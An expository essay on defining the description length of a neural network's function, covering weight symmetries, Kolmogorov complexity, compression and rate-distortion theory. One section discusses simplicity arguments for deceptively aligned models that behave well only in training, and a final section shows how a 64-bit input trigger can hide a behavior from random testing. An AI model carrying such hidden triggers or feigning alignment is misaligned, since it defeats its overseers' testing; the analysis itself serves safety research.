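# Does the description length of a neural network's function depend on its inputs?

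## What does it mean to describe a network's function in bits?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a label for the image or a probability for each possible next word. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs on example data are good. A large language model has billions of weights, and developers usually release it with 16 or 32 bits per weight, a format known as full precision. At 16 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes.

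Engineers often cut such a file to about a quarter of its size, and the smaller model gives nearly the same results on ordinary inputs. The file's size is a weight code length, the number of bits that some code uses to store the weights. The function description length is the length in bits of the shortest description of what the network computes, whatever its weights. Concluding from the smaller file that the network only ever held a quarter as much information as the original file confuses these two quantities. Anyone can measure a weight code length by checking the file's size on disk, but function description length is a theoretical quantity and presents most of the difficulty.

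### Many weight settings, one function

The two lengths differ partly because different weights can compute the same function. A network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called hidden units, between its input and its output. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with the weights into and out of each, leaves the output unchanged because the next layer only adds up what it receives. A layer of d units therefore has d! (d factorial) orderings that all compute the same function (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). Many networks also use the ReLU rule, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In these networks, doubling everything that comes into a unit and halving everything that goes out also leaves the output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025)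 catalogs these and other cases, including one in the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind language models.

These symmetries account for only a small share of a network's bits. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has a million weights, or 16 million bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one of the 1,000! orderings of the hidden units takes about 8,500 bits. Fixing the scale of every unit saves roughly one weight per unit, or another 16,000 bits. Together that is about 0.15% of the file, so these symmetries prove that the two lengths differ but don't explain why a file can shrink by three quarters.

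Whether two networks compute the same function depends on which inputs are considered. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds* defines two networks as functionally equivalent "on an input domain" if they give the same output for every input in that domain. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that a symmetry may hold over all possible data, over a subset, or under a particular distribution.

### The shortest program

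Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the standard theory of shortest descriptions in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is, roughly, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print. A record of 10,000 coin tosses almost never has a program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

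The definition also applies to functions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) defines the complexity K(f) of a function f as the length of the shortest program that computes f. This is the theory's closest concept to a function's description length.

K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A Java compiler written in LISP, followed by the shortest Java program for an object, is a LISP description of that object. The shortest LISP description is therefore longer than the Java program by at most the size of the compiler, which is the same for every object. This constant may still be large, and Grünwald and Vitányi accept that an exact figure for the complexity of one particular object is "not very meaningful". A constant of a few million bits hardly matters to the total length of a network of many billions of bits, but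 it could matter a great deal in a comparison of two networks whose descriptions differ by fifty bits.

K is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary object and return its complexity. But people can run an ordinary compressor such as gzip and treat the result as an upper estimate. Similarly, each successful compression of a network gives an upper bound on some description length. Failing to compress it further proves very little, since a better scheme may exist.

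To connect K to actual weights, Shaw and colleagues start from a code for weight settings and give each function the length of the shortest weight setting that computes it:

L(f) = the minimum of L(w) over all weight settings w that compute f.

The weights must have finite precision, because an arbitrary real number has no finite code. Describing the function then never takes more bits than describing the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a version of this for the map from an input to a network's internal representation. The information that the map carries about the training inputs is at most the entropy of the weights (their average information content), which is at most their average code length. The weights' code length is only an upper bound, and the function's description can be much shorter.

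### Bits for the model, bits for the data

The minimum description length principle, a practical relative of Kolmogorov complexity, treats learning as compression. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes the total length of its simplest form, the two-part code, as L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis H and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D with the help of H. His example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A polynomial with many high-precision coefficients takes more bits to describe than a straight line but leaves smaller errors to record. The principle picks the hypothesis with the smallest total.

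For a network that labels images, one can picture a sender who has the images and their labels, and a receiver who has only the images. The sender transmits the network's weights, then the labels, coded according to the network's predictions. A correct label that the network rated at 50% takes one bit, and one that it rated at 99% takes about a seventieth of a bit. Most of the bits go to the weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) works this out for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. Listing the labels without a network takes 166,000 bits. Sending a network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, before the sender has transmitted any labels.

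More efficient codes for the weights narrow the gap but don't close it. In their comparison, a CIFAR-10 network needed more than 428 million bits when stored plainly and more than 14 million when heavily compressed. They then measured a code that sends no weights. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, each coded with a network trained on the earlier blocks, and the receiver repeats the training at every step. The whole message took 45,300 bits, after which the receiver can rebuild a network with 93.3% test accuracy, the same as the compressed one.

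A receiver who already has the images and the training code can identify the network from those 45,300 bits, about a three-hundredth of the bits that the compressed weights took. Because the receiver needs both, the 45,300 bits alone are not a description length for the function. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and quite a short one under another, and weight files are a clear example.

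### Lossless and lossy compression

Lossless compression lets the user recover the original exactly. It works on weights because the usual formats use more bits than they need. In BF16, a common 16-bit format that *Huff-LLM* (2025) describes, each weight has one sign bit, eight exponent bits for its rough size and seven bits for its finer digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that only around 40 of the 256 possible exponent values ever occur in the weights of recent language models, and *ZipServ* (2026) reports that the eight exponent bits hold only 2.57 to 2.74 bits of information. Compressing the exponents to that size reduces each weight from 16 bits to about 10.6. Since every weight is recovered exactly, the network's output is the same on every input, and there is no need to decide which inputs count.

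To go much lower, engineers accept loss. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest allowed value, while popular methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the stored values more carefully. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) reports that around 4 bits per weight has become the standard target where memory is short. It also cites a finding that GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits can reduce accuracy by 3 to 5% on some complex tasks.

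Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. It usually removes weights that are already small or whose removal should barely change the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) define how far a network compresses relative to how much extra loss one is willing to accept.

Calibration data is the small sample of inputs that a compression method uses to determine which weight errors matter. The engineer runs the sample through the network and measures how much a given change in the weights affects the outputs. The engineer can then round the weights that matter little on the sample more coarsely.

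### Five weights rounded by hand

A toy network shows what rounding does to a function. It has five inputs, each either on or off, and one weight per input. The network adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and its output is "yes" if the sum is above zero and "no" otherwise. Rounding to a grid with a step of 0.1 gives:

| Input | Original weight | Rounded weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
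| 1 | 0.34 | 0.3 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.3 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −0.2 | −0.04 |
| 5 | −0.17 | −0.2 | −0.03 |

The original weights take 80 bits, at 16 bits each. A grid of eight values, from −0.4 to 0.3, needs 3 bits per weight, so the rounded weights take 15 bits. The receiver must also know where the grid starts and how large its step is. Sending those two numbers at 16 bits each raises the total to 47 bits, but in a real network many weights share one grid, so the extra bits per weight are few. The typical error here is 0.03, close to the 0.029 given by the rule of thumb Helcig and colleagues use, that the variance of the error is one-twelfth of the square of the step. Halving the step would halve the typical error and require one more bit per weight.

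Five on-off inputs allow 32 combinations, and the two networks agree on 31 of them. They differ only when inputs 1, 4 and 5 are on and the other two are off. In that case the original network's sum is 0.34 − 0.16 − 0.17 = 0.01, which gives a "yes", while the rounded network's sum is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, which gives a "no".

The rounded network's function can be stated briefly. It answers "yes" if at least two of the first three inputs are on, or if exactly one of them is on and inputs 4 and 5 are not both on. The original network follows the same rule with one exception, which takes five bits to specify because there are 32 possible input combinations. Once sender and receiver have agreed on an order for the combinations, a list of the 32 answers describes either function completely in 32 bits, far fewer than 80.

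The 15 bits describe the rounded network's function on every input. They describe the original network's function only if we leave out the odd combination or accept one disagreement in 32 inputs. Leaving that combination out seems harmless if users never send it, but it is the only input that matters if an attacker chooses what to send. A description length that permits the omission must come with an input distribution, which gives each possible input a probability, and a tolerance for error.

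### Why it matters for arguments about safety

Some of the best-known arguments about dangerous AI rest on description length. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a 2022 talk, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers a model that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. He measures a model's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm in its weights. He argues that training tends to find simple models, and that deceptive models may well be the simpler ones because almost any long-term goal can motivate the deception. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes the related argument that training can favor a simpler and less well-aligned behavior even when the data single out the aligned one as best. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a similar preference for simplicity when models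 are trained by reward.

Hubinger's aligned and deceptive models behave identically throughout training. He illustrates the general problem with a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. "Sort by color" and "sort by shape" fit that data equally well, and they give different answers only when someone swaps the colors. If a description only has to match a network's outputs on the training inputs, both rules have the same shortest description, and so do the aligned and deceptive models. The simplicity of the function then cannot favor either model. For the argument to work at the level of functions, the description must also cover a specified set of inputs outside training.

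Hubinger could reply that he means the length of the algorithm inside the network, and that two algorithms of different lengths can produce the same outputs. That seems right, but it implies that a compression experiment that checks only outputs does not measure the length of the original algorithm, so it is weak evidence for or against his claim.

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often "problematically vague" about which notion they mean. He distinguishes the length of a rewritten program from the number of weights that a network uses for an algorithm, and doubts that one can always ignore the constant that depends on the choice of programming language. He roughly estimates that a simpler goal saves a deceptive model at most about 50 weights out of a trillion, at one bit per weight. *Counting arguments provide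 no evidence for AI doom* objects to a different step, which treats the type of model with the most members as the most likely. It argues that the same reasoning would predict that large networks overfit their training data, which they mostly do not.

The opposite inference, that a simple function is safe, has problems too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), which models training as a two-part code, cites studies in which a preference for simple functions made networks rely on misleading features and fail when the inputs changed. A small file can also contain a small exception to otherwise safe behavior. If Carlsmith's estimate is even roughly right, a safe goal and an unsafe one could differ by fifty bits, while quantizing a trillion-weight model from 16 bits per weight to 4 removes twelve trillion bits.

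## Can description length be defined with no input distribution at all?

The obvious way to define description length without an input distribution is to require the right output on every input. Exact description length is the length in bits of the shortest description that does this for a stated set of allowed inputs, called the domain. How often each input occurs doesn't affect this length.

### Writing out the whole table

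This works well for very small networks. The toy network's table of answers took 32 bits, and a table for any yes-or-no function of seven on-off inputs takes 128. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) drew random weights 100 million times for a seven-input network with ten layers, each 40 units wide, and wrote each resulting function as a string of 128 bits. They estimated each string's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on the same idea as gzip, and found that simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones. The network has more than 13,000 weights, which take over 200,000 bits at 16 bits each, but any function it can compute can be described by its 128-bit table and a short instruction for reading it. Neither the table's length nor the Lempel-Ziv estimate depends on how likely each of the 128 inputs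 is.

The table soon becomes too large to write out. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens and a context of only ten tokens, it has 10^50 possible inputs. A computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need 10^32 seconds, more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe. The exact description length is still a definite number, because a short program can be right on every row of such a table. But nobody can confirm that a proposed description is exact by checking every row.

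A mathematical proof can sometimes take the place of the table. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows how hard such proofs can be to find. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, an efficient algorithm decides whether two networks compute the same function. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is easy to check an input on which the networks differ, but no known method settles every case in a reasonable time.

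The proof starts from a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables and builds a network with two hidden layers. The network's output is zero everywhere except in tiny boxes around the assignments that make the formula true. With 100 variables and one such assignment, the box takes up about 10^-170 of the unit cube's volume. If no assignment makes the formula true, "always zero" describes the function completely, and the network needs no hidden units. Anyone who could always find the smallest network for such a function could therefore solve the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in computer science.

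Random testing would almost certainly miss the box. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) reports that comparing two networks on a billion sampled inputs takes under an hour, but finding their largest difference over all inputs is NP-hard even to approximate. These hardness results are worst-case and concern contrived networks. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that the difficulty should persist for typical weights, because every contrived setting has typical ones arbitrarily close to it. It offers this as strong evidence but does not prove it. Formal checking does succeed on some small networks.

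### Removing and merging units

One kind of network allows an exact answer without any table. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studies networks with one hidden layer that use tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. With one input x and h hidden units, such a network computes

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h x + c_h).

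Each unit has an incoming weight b, a bias c and an outgoing weight a, and d is a constant added to the output. The rank of a weight setting is the smallest number of hidden units with which a network of this kind can compute the same function at every real x. Four rules reduce the number of units without changing the function:

- If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, it contributes nothing and can go.
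- If its incoming weight is zero, it contributes the constant a tanh(c), which can move into d.
- If two units have the same incoming weight and the same bias, one unit can replace them, with the sum of their outgoing weights.
- If two units have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases, one unit can replace them, with the difference of their outgoing weights, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

For example, 2tanh(x) + 3tanh(x) uses two units, but it equals 5tanh(x), so its rank is 1. Adding a third unit, 5tanh(−x), makes the function zero everywhere, so its rank is then 0.

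Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if none of these rules applies to a network, it cannot lose a unit without changing its function. An algorithm can therefore find the rank by applying the rules until none applies. Farrugia-Roberts gives one that sorts the units by incoming weight and bias, so its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of units.

Rank is defined by the function alone, without an input distribution. It counts units, not bits, because the weights are real numbers and may have infinitely many digits. If p bits are enough for each number in the reduced network, a function of rank r takes at most (3r + 1)p bits to describe.

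But exact rank doesn't measure how close a function is to one of lower rank. The function 2tanh(x) + 3tanh(1.001x) has rank 2 because the two incoming weights differ, even though a single tanh unit can closely approximate it. Replacing it with 5tanh(x) changes the output by at most about 0.0013 at any x, with the largest change near x = 0.77. Using the weighted average of the two incoming weights instead gives 5tanh(1.0006x), and the error is less than a millionth at every x.

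We should expect to find near-redundancies rather than exact ones. Farrugia-Roberts notes that the weight settings with an exact redundancy have zero volume among all settings, so a network with random weights almost surely has full rank. Training does not pick weights at random, and he cites work by Casper and colleagues in which trained networks had many units with weak or closely correlated outputs. Removing or merging those units had little effect on performance.

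### A tolerance that holds at every input

The definition can allow some error without using an input distribution. A worst-case tolerance ε limits the error at every allowed input, not only on average. The description length of f is then the length of the shortest program that computes any function g such that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the domain. With a tolerance of 0.002, the network in the last example needs only one hidden unit.

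Exact equality sorts functions into separate groups, because if f equals g and g equals h, then f equals h. Equality within a tolerance need not have this property, as *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) points out. For example, with a tolerance of 0.002, the constants 0 and 0.004 both match 0.002 but don't match each other. Two functions within tolerance of each other can also have different description lengths, since each has its own set of acceptable replacements. Checking is still hard with a tolerance. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that establishing a worst-case tolerance between two ReLU networks is coNP-complete.

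Farrugia-Roberts puts the tolerance on the weights instead. He defines the proximate rank of a weight setting as the lowest rank among all settings whose weights each differ from the original by at most ε. A simple algorithm finds an upper bound by going through the units in turn and grouping those with similar incoming weights and biases. Deciding whether the proximate rank is at or below a given number is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP.

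The proof treats each unit as a point on a plane, with its incoming weight and its bias as coordinates. Merging nearby units then amounts to covering the points with squares of side 2ε, and the lowest rank corresponds to the fewest squares. Farrugia-Roberts places the points along the wires of a circuit diagram for a logical formula, so that a small enough cover exists only if some assignment makes the formula true. He cautions that this is a worst-case result, that people routinely get good answers to other NP-complete problems, and that even a loose upper bound can prove that a network is compressible.

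Proximate rank has a more basic flaw as a definition of function description length, because it depends on the weights as well as the function. Suppose ε is 0.1, and compare two networks that both compute 0.2tanh(0.2x). Each has a second unit that does nothing because its outgoing weight is 0. In the first network, the second unit's incoming weight is also 0. Changing weights by at most 0.1 turns this network into 0.1tanh(0.1x) − 0.1tanh(0.1x), which is zero everywhere, so its proximate rank is 0. In the other network, the second unit's incoming weight is 0.5, which is too far from 0.2 for the two units to cancel, so its proximate rank is 1. Setting a tolerance on outputs rather than weights avoids this problem, but it requires comparing the functions across the whole domain.

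### Eleven bits per weight

Bit-exact compression of language models avoids the comparison, because it recovers every original weight. The savings come from the exponent bits, which are mostly predictable. A weight's exponent specifies which two consecutive powers of two its size lies between. Trained weights cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so most of their sizes fall within a few doublings of one another. In an exact bell curve whose standard deviation is a power of two, 27% of the weights are between one and two standard deviations from zero, 30% between a half and one, and 19% between a quarter and a half. For this curve, seven consecutive exponents cover 97.5% of the weights, and the average information in an exponent is about 2.5 bits.

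Real models come close to this. *ZipServ* examined 3,875 weight matrices from four families of language models and found that the seven most common exponents were consecutive in 99.6% of the matrices and covered 97.1% of the weights on average. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) derives limits of 1.6 and 2.67 bits for the exponent's information when the weights follow a bell-like curve. The measured values are around the top of that range. The sign and the seven finer digits look almost random, so these eight bits still have to be stored.

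*70% Size, 100% Accuracy* introduced DFloat11, a format that gives common exponents short codewords and rare ones long codewords. Across 15 models, it needed 10.87 to 11.49 bits per weight instead of 16. Llama-3.1-405B shrank from 812 to 551 gigabytes, small enough to run on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte processors. The developers compared the decompressed weight matrices with the originals and found that every bit matched.

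The exact description length of each of these models is therefore at most about 11 bits per weight, plus the length of a relatively small program that unpacks the weights and runs the network. This bound also covers inputs that nobody has tried. The compression results are very little help in estimating how far the true value lies below it.

In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that 16-bit weights hold 11 to 12 bits of information each, and they build a code that comes within 0.01 to 0.1 bits of that limit. They describe the limit as the "minimum achievable footprint under any lossless encoding", but it holds only for codes that treat every weight as a separate draw from the same list of frequencies. This is because they calculate it from how often each value occurs in a weight matrix. Shuffling the weights would wreck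 the network but leave those counts, and therefore the limit, unchanged.

A frequency count can greatly overestimate the description length of an untrained network's weights. It would suggest more than ten bits per weight, but the weights usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, so a short program and a starting number can reproduce billions of them exactly. Training presumably destroys most of this shortcut unless the description can include the training run and its data. No one knows what other regularities training leaves in the weights.

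Even when a network's weights have no shorter code, its function may have one, because many weight settings compute the same function. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) uses this to further compress transformers already pruned with a method called SliceGPT. In these models, unlike in standard transformers, one can rotate certain weight matrices and undo the rotation in the next ones without changing the output. If M equally likely settings are equivalent, specifying one of them wastes log₂ M bits. The sender can recover those bits by using the next part of the message to choose the rotation. The receiver works out the rotation from the weights and reads that part of the message from it, so it doesn't have to be sent separately.

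The method saved 3 to 5% of the file size, but it was not quite exact, because rotating numbers of limited precision introduces rounding errors. He and colleagues reduced these errors by sending a small correction along with the weights. So the plain code for the weights is not the shortest possible description, but nobody has shown that a much shorter one exists.

### Every input in which domain?

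"Every input" has no meaning until we specify the possible inputs. For example, if a network outputs 1 + tanh(x − 50), the output is at most about 4 × 10^-35 for x between −10 and 10, but nearly 2 for x above 53. With any realistic tolerance, "always zero" is a good description of the network if inputs stay between −10 and 10, and a very bad one if they can reach 60.

Requiring exact equality seems to remove the dependence on inputs in pure mathematics, but not on a computer. If two tanh networks agree on any interval, however short, they agree everywhere, so mathematically this network has rank 1 even on the narrow range. But for x between −10 and 10, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(x − 50) to exactly −1, so the network's output is exactly zero. The computed unit is therefore exactly redundant on this domain, though it is essential on another.

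The description length of a ReLU network depends on the domain even without rounding, since a unit that computes relu(x − 50) is exactly zero whenever x is 50 or less. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) use this to compress networks by finding stable units, which are either always off or always on for valid inputs. Their method can remove units that are always off and merge units that are always on, because the latter only add and multiply. For networks that read MNIST's 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the domain is every image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Running the training images through the network quickly identifies many units that are sometimes on and sometimes off. An optimization program then has to prove that the remaining units never switch anywhere in the domain.

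Serra and colleagues trained MNIST networks with a penalty that favors small weights but does not reduce accuracy, then removed about 20% of the units and 40% of the connections. On CIFAR-10 they removed up to 56% of the connections. Each smaller network gives the same output as the original on every image in the domain, including pure noise. This guarantee does not cover inputs outside the domain, such as an image with a pixel value of 1.5.

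Even a proof of this kind assumes exact arithmetic, so a computer's results may differ slightly. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) rewrites a network by merging units that can never switch off. It proves that the new version is exact for all non-negative inputs to that layer, yet the two versions' scores still differ by about 3 × 10^-5 in 32-bit arithmetic. A claim of exact equality therefore needs to specify the arithmetic as well as the domain, or allow a small worst-case tolerance.

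The choice of domain matters most when the outputs have no upper limit. Replacing 2relu(x) + 3relu(1.001x) with 5relu(x) causes an error of 0.003x for positive x. This error is at most 0.03 for inputs up to 10, but it has no limit over all real numbers, so the replacement cannot meet any worst-case tolerance there.

Still, specifying a domain requires much less than specifying a distribution. For a released language model, a natural domain is every token sequence that the software accepts. A description that is exact on that domain is also exact on any smaller one, and it satisfies any tolerance under any input distribution. The exact description length is therefore at least as large as any other length one might define for the same function. However, the description must reproduce the model's output on meaningless strings of tokens as faithfully as on ordinary questions.

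### Predicting without assumptions about sampling

Algorithmic information theory, the field that grew out of Kolmogorov complexity, gives one good reason to care about a description length defined without an input distribution. Most theories of learning assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. In *From SLT to AIT*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, Bushnaq (2025) derives limits on prediction error without this assumption.

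The post begins with an idealized learner called Solomonoff induction. For each input in turn, the learner predicts the probability that the label is "yes" and then receives the true label. It combines the predictions of all programs up to some length, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. The loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability the learner gave to the true label. The total expected loss exceeds the unavoidable loss from random noise in the labels by at most the length of the shortest program that generates the labels. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the excess never passes 1,000 bits, however many inputs there are and whatever order they come in.

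Bushnaq then replaces programs with neural networks. The learner starts with equal belief in all weight settings within a large box and updates its beliefs after each label. For any reference setting w* in the box, any tolerance ε and any N inputs from a domain X,

total expected cost of the learner ≤ C + Nε + total expected cost of using w* throughout.

Here C is −log₂ of the fraction of settings in the box that match w*. A setting matches if its log-probabilities for both labels are within ε bits of those of w* at every input in X, so ε is a worst-case tolerance.

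The proof is short and correct. The product of the learner's successive predictions is the average, over all weight settings in the box, of the probability each assigns to the full sequence of labels. Dropping every setting that doesn't match w* can only lower this average. Each remaining setting assigns the sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* does. Taking logarithms gives the three terms on the right. None of these steps depends on where the inputs come from, so the limit holds even if an opponent picks them from X.

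C is a kind of description length, the number of bits needed to single out a function by its share of the box. Like He and colleagues' code, it is shorter when more weight settings compute the same function, though C also counts settings that compute nearly the same function. The architecture and the box take the place of the programming language.

The bound needs no input distribution, but it depends heavily on the domain X, as an example with a single weight w between −8 and 8 shows. Let the network give "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + 2^(−wx)), and let w* be 0, so that the reference always answers 50%. With a tolerance of half a bit and inputs between −1 and 1, w can be anywhere from −0.87 to 0.87, and C is 3.2 bits. If the inputs run from −10 to 10, w can only be between −0.087 and 0.087, and C rises to 6.5 bits. Over all real inputs, only w = 0 qualifies, and C is infinite. Bushnaq similarly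 notes that if an image classifier will never see images above a certain brightness, leaving them out of X may make C smaller.

Singular learning theory uses a quantity similar to C that requires a match with the true labels only on average over the training distribution (the local learning coefficient describes how that version behaves at small tolerances). When w* reproduces the true label probabilities, any setting that matches it everywhere also matches on average, so C's stricter condition leaves an equal or smaller share of the box, and C must be at least as large as the other quantity. Bushnaq guesses that C would usbe the smaller of the two, which looks like a mistake, but the error bound doesn't rely on it. The post leaves open how to estimate C for a real network.

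The bound also limits only the total error, and only for a learner that keeps learning. Suppose C is 1,000 bits, ε is 0.0001, and w* predicts a million labels almost perfectly. The learner's excess loss is then at most 1,100 bits, or about a thousandth of a bit per prediction. Giving the true label a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten bits of loss, so the bound allows 110 such confident mistakes, and the learner could make all of them on an attacker's first 110 unusual requests. The learner recovers from these mistakes only because someone supplies the right answer after each one. The bound does not apply to a released model with fixed weights, which gets no such corrections.

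## What changes once an input distribution and a tolerance are allowed?

A description that must be right on every allowed input spends bits on inputs that may never occur. Distribution-relative description length relaxes this requirement. It needs an input distribution D and a tolerance e, the largest average error we are willing to accept. For a function f,

K(f; D, e) = the length of the shortest program whose average error against f, over inputs drawn from D, is at most e.

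The measure of error depends on the type of output. For yes-or-no answers, the error on an input is 1 if the program and f disagree and 0 if they agree, so the average error is the probability that they disagree. For numerical outputs, people often use the squared difference. For language models, which output probabilities, a common choice is the KL divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from one distribution with a code designed for another.

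The toy network with five weights shows how much D matters. Its rounded version gives the wrong answer on one of the 32 input combinations. If all combinations are equally likely, the disagreement rate is about 3%, so at a tolerance of 5% the rounded network's short rule also describes the original. If half of all requests use that combination, the rule is wrong half the time.

At zero tolerance, a program has to match f on every input to which D gives a positive probability, so this is exact description length with those inputs as the domain. At any positive tolerance, the size of each probability matters too. If another distribution makes no input more than k times as likely as it is under D, the average error grows by at most a factor of k. With k = 100, an error of 10^-5 can grow to at most 10^-3. But an attacker who keeps sending one rare request may make it billions of times as likely,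 and the bound then no longer guarantees a small error.

### Rate-distortion theory

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes the same trade-off for data, between the number of bits per item (the rate) and the average error after decoding (the distortion). The standard example is a number drawn from a bell curve with variance σ². Sending it with a mean squared error of e takes at least ½ log₂(σ²/e) bits. Halving the typical error divides e by four, which adds one bit, as it did when we rounded the toy network's weights.

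*Rate Distortion For Model Compression* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applies rate-distortion theory to a network's weights. For networks with numerical outputs, the distortion is the squared difference between the outputs of the original and compressed networks, averaged over the inputs. The input distribution enters only through this distortion, since neither the weights nor the file that stores them contains it.

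The problem has been solved for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The solution assumes that the weights are drawn from a bell curve and that the inputs are uncorrelated and average zero. An error in a weight then matters in proportion to the mean square of that weight's input. Suppose there are two weights, each with variance 1, and the tolerance is 0.02. If the inputs have mean squares of 1 and 0.01, the best code uses 3.3 bits for the first weight and none for the second, which the receiver sets to zero. If the second input also has a mean square of 1, each weight needs 3.3 bits, so the total doubles to 6.6 bits although the weights and the tolerance are the same.

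Strictly, these figures are averages for compressing a long series of models drawn from one distribution, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice there is only one model to compress. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* gives a version for single objects. It defines the rate-distortion function of a string x as the smallest Kolmogorov complexity of any y whose distortion from x is at most a given amount. This definition applies to a small yes-or-no function if its answers to all possible inputs are written out as one string. One of the paper's distortion measures is the fraction of positions at which two strings differ, which here is the disagreement rate under uniform inputs. Weighting each position by the probability of its input under D gives K(f; D, e), up to a constant.

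They also prove that these curves can have almost any shape within broad limits, and that two strings of the same length can have very different curves. So even if we know how many bits a function needs at one tolerance, we may know little about how many it needs at a tighter one.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) applied the single-object theory to small transformers they trained on arithmetic modulo 113. They simplified the weight matrices, rounded the result and ran an ordinary file compressor on it, keeping the smallest file for which the loss changed by less than a set tolerance. This compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better than naive methods. In networks that eventually learned the general rule, the compressed size rose while they memorized examples and fell when they began to generalize. Looser tolerances gave smaller sizes at every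 stage.

Their distortion measure is the change in average loss. Keeping that change small is a weaker requirement than agreeing with the original network, since two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20%. The compressed sizes are therefore upper bounds on the description length of some network that does about as well on the data, but that network may not compute nearly the same function.

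### A 64-bit trigger

We can work out the description length at every tolerance for an artificial example. Let g be a very simple function, such as one that answers "no" to every input, and let s be a string of 64 random bits. The function f answers "yes" when the first 64 bits of the input match s, and otherwise gives the same answer as g. The string s is a trigger, a rare feature of the input that switches on a different behavior.

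The shortest exact description of f is about 64 bits longer than that of g. A program for f can consist of g's program, an instruction to compare the first 64 bits with s, and s itself. A much shorter program almost certainly doesn't exist, because anyone who had it could find s by trying all 2^64 openings until the program returned "yes". The search would take a very long time, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't limit running time. The program would therefore be a short description of 64 coin tosses, and a sequence of 64 coin tosses almost never has one.

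On a uniformly random input, f and g differ with probability 2^-64, or about 5 × 10^-20. At any larger tolerance, g's program counts as a description of f, so describing f takes no extra bits. Someone who tested a billion random inputs per second would need about 585 years, on average, to find one on which f and g differ.

Now suppose D puts 1% of its probability on inputs that begin with s and spreads the other 99% evenly over the rest. Answering "no" every time is wrong on 1% of inputs. A better program stores only the first k bits of s and answers "yes" whenever the input begins with them. It never misses the trigger, but it gives a false "yes" on about 0.99 × 2^-k of inputs.

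| Tolerance | Bits of s to store | Disagreement rate under D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.00097 |
| 10^-6 | 20 | 9.4 × 10^-7 |
| 10^-9 | 30 | 9.2 × 10^-10 |
| 0 | 64 | 0 |

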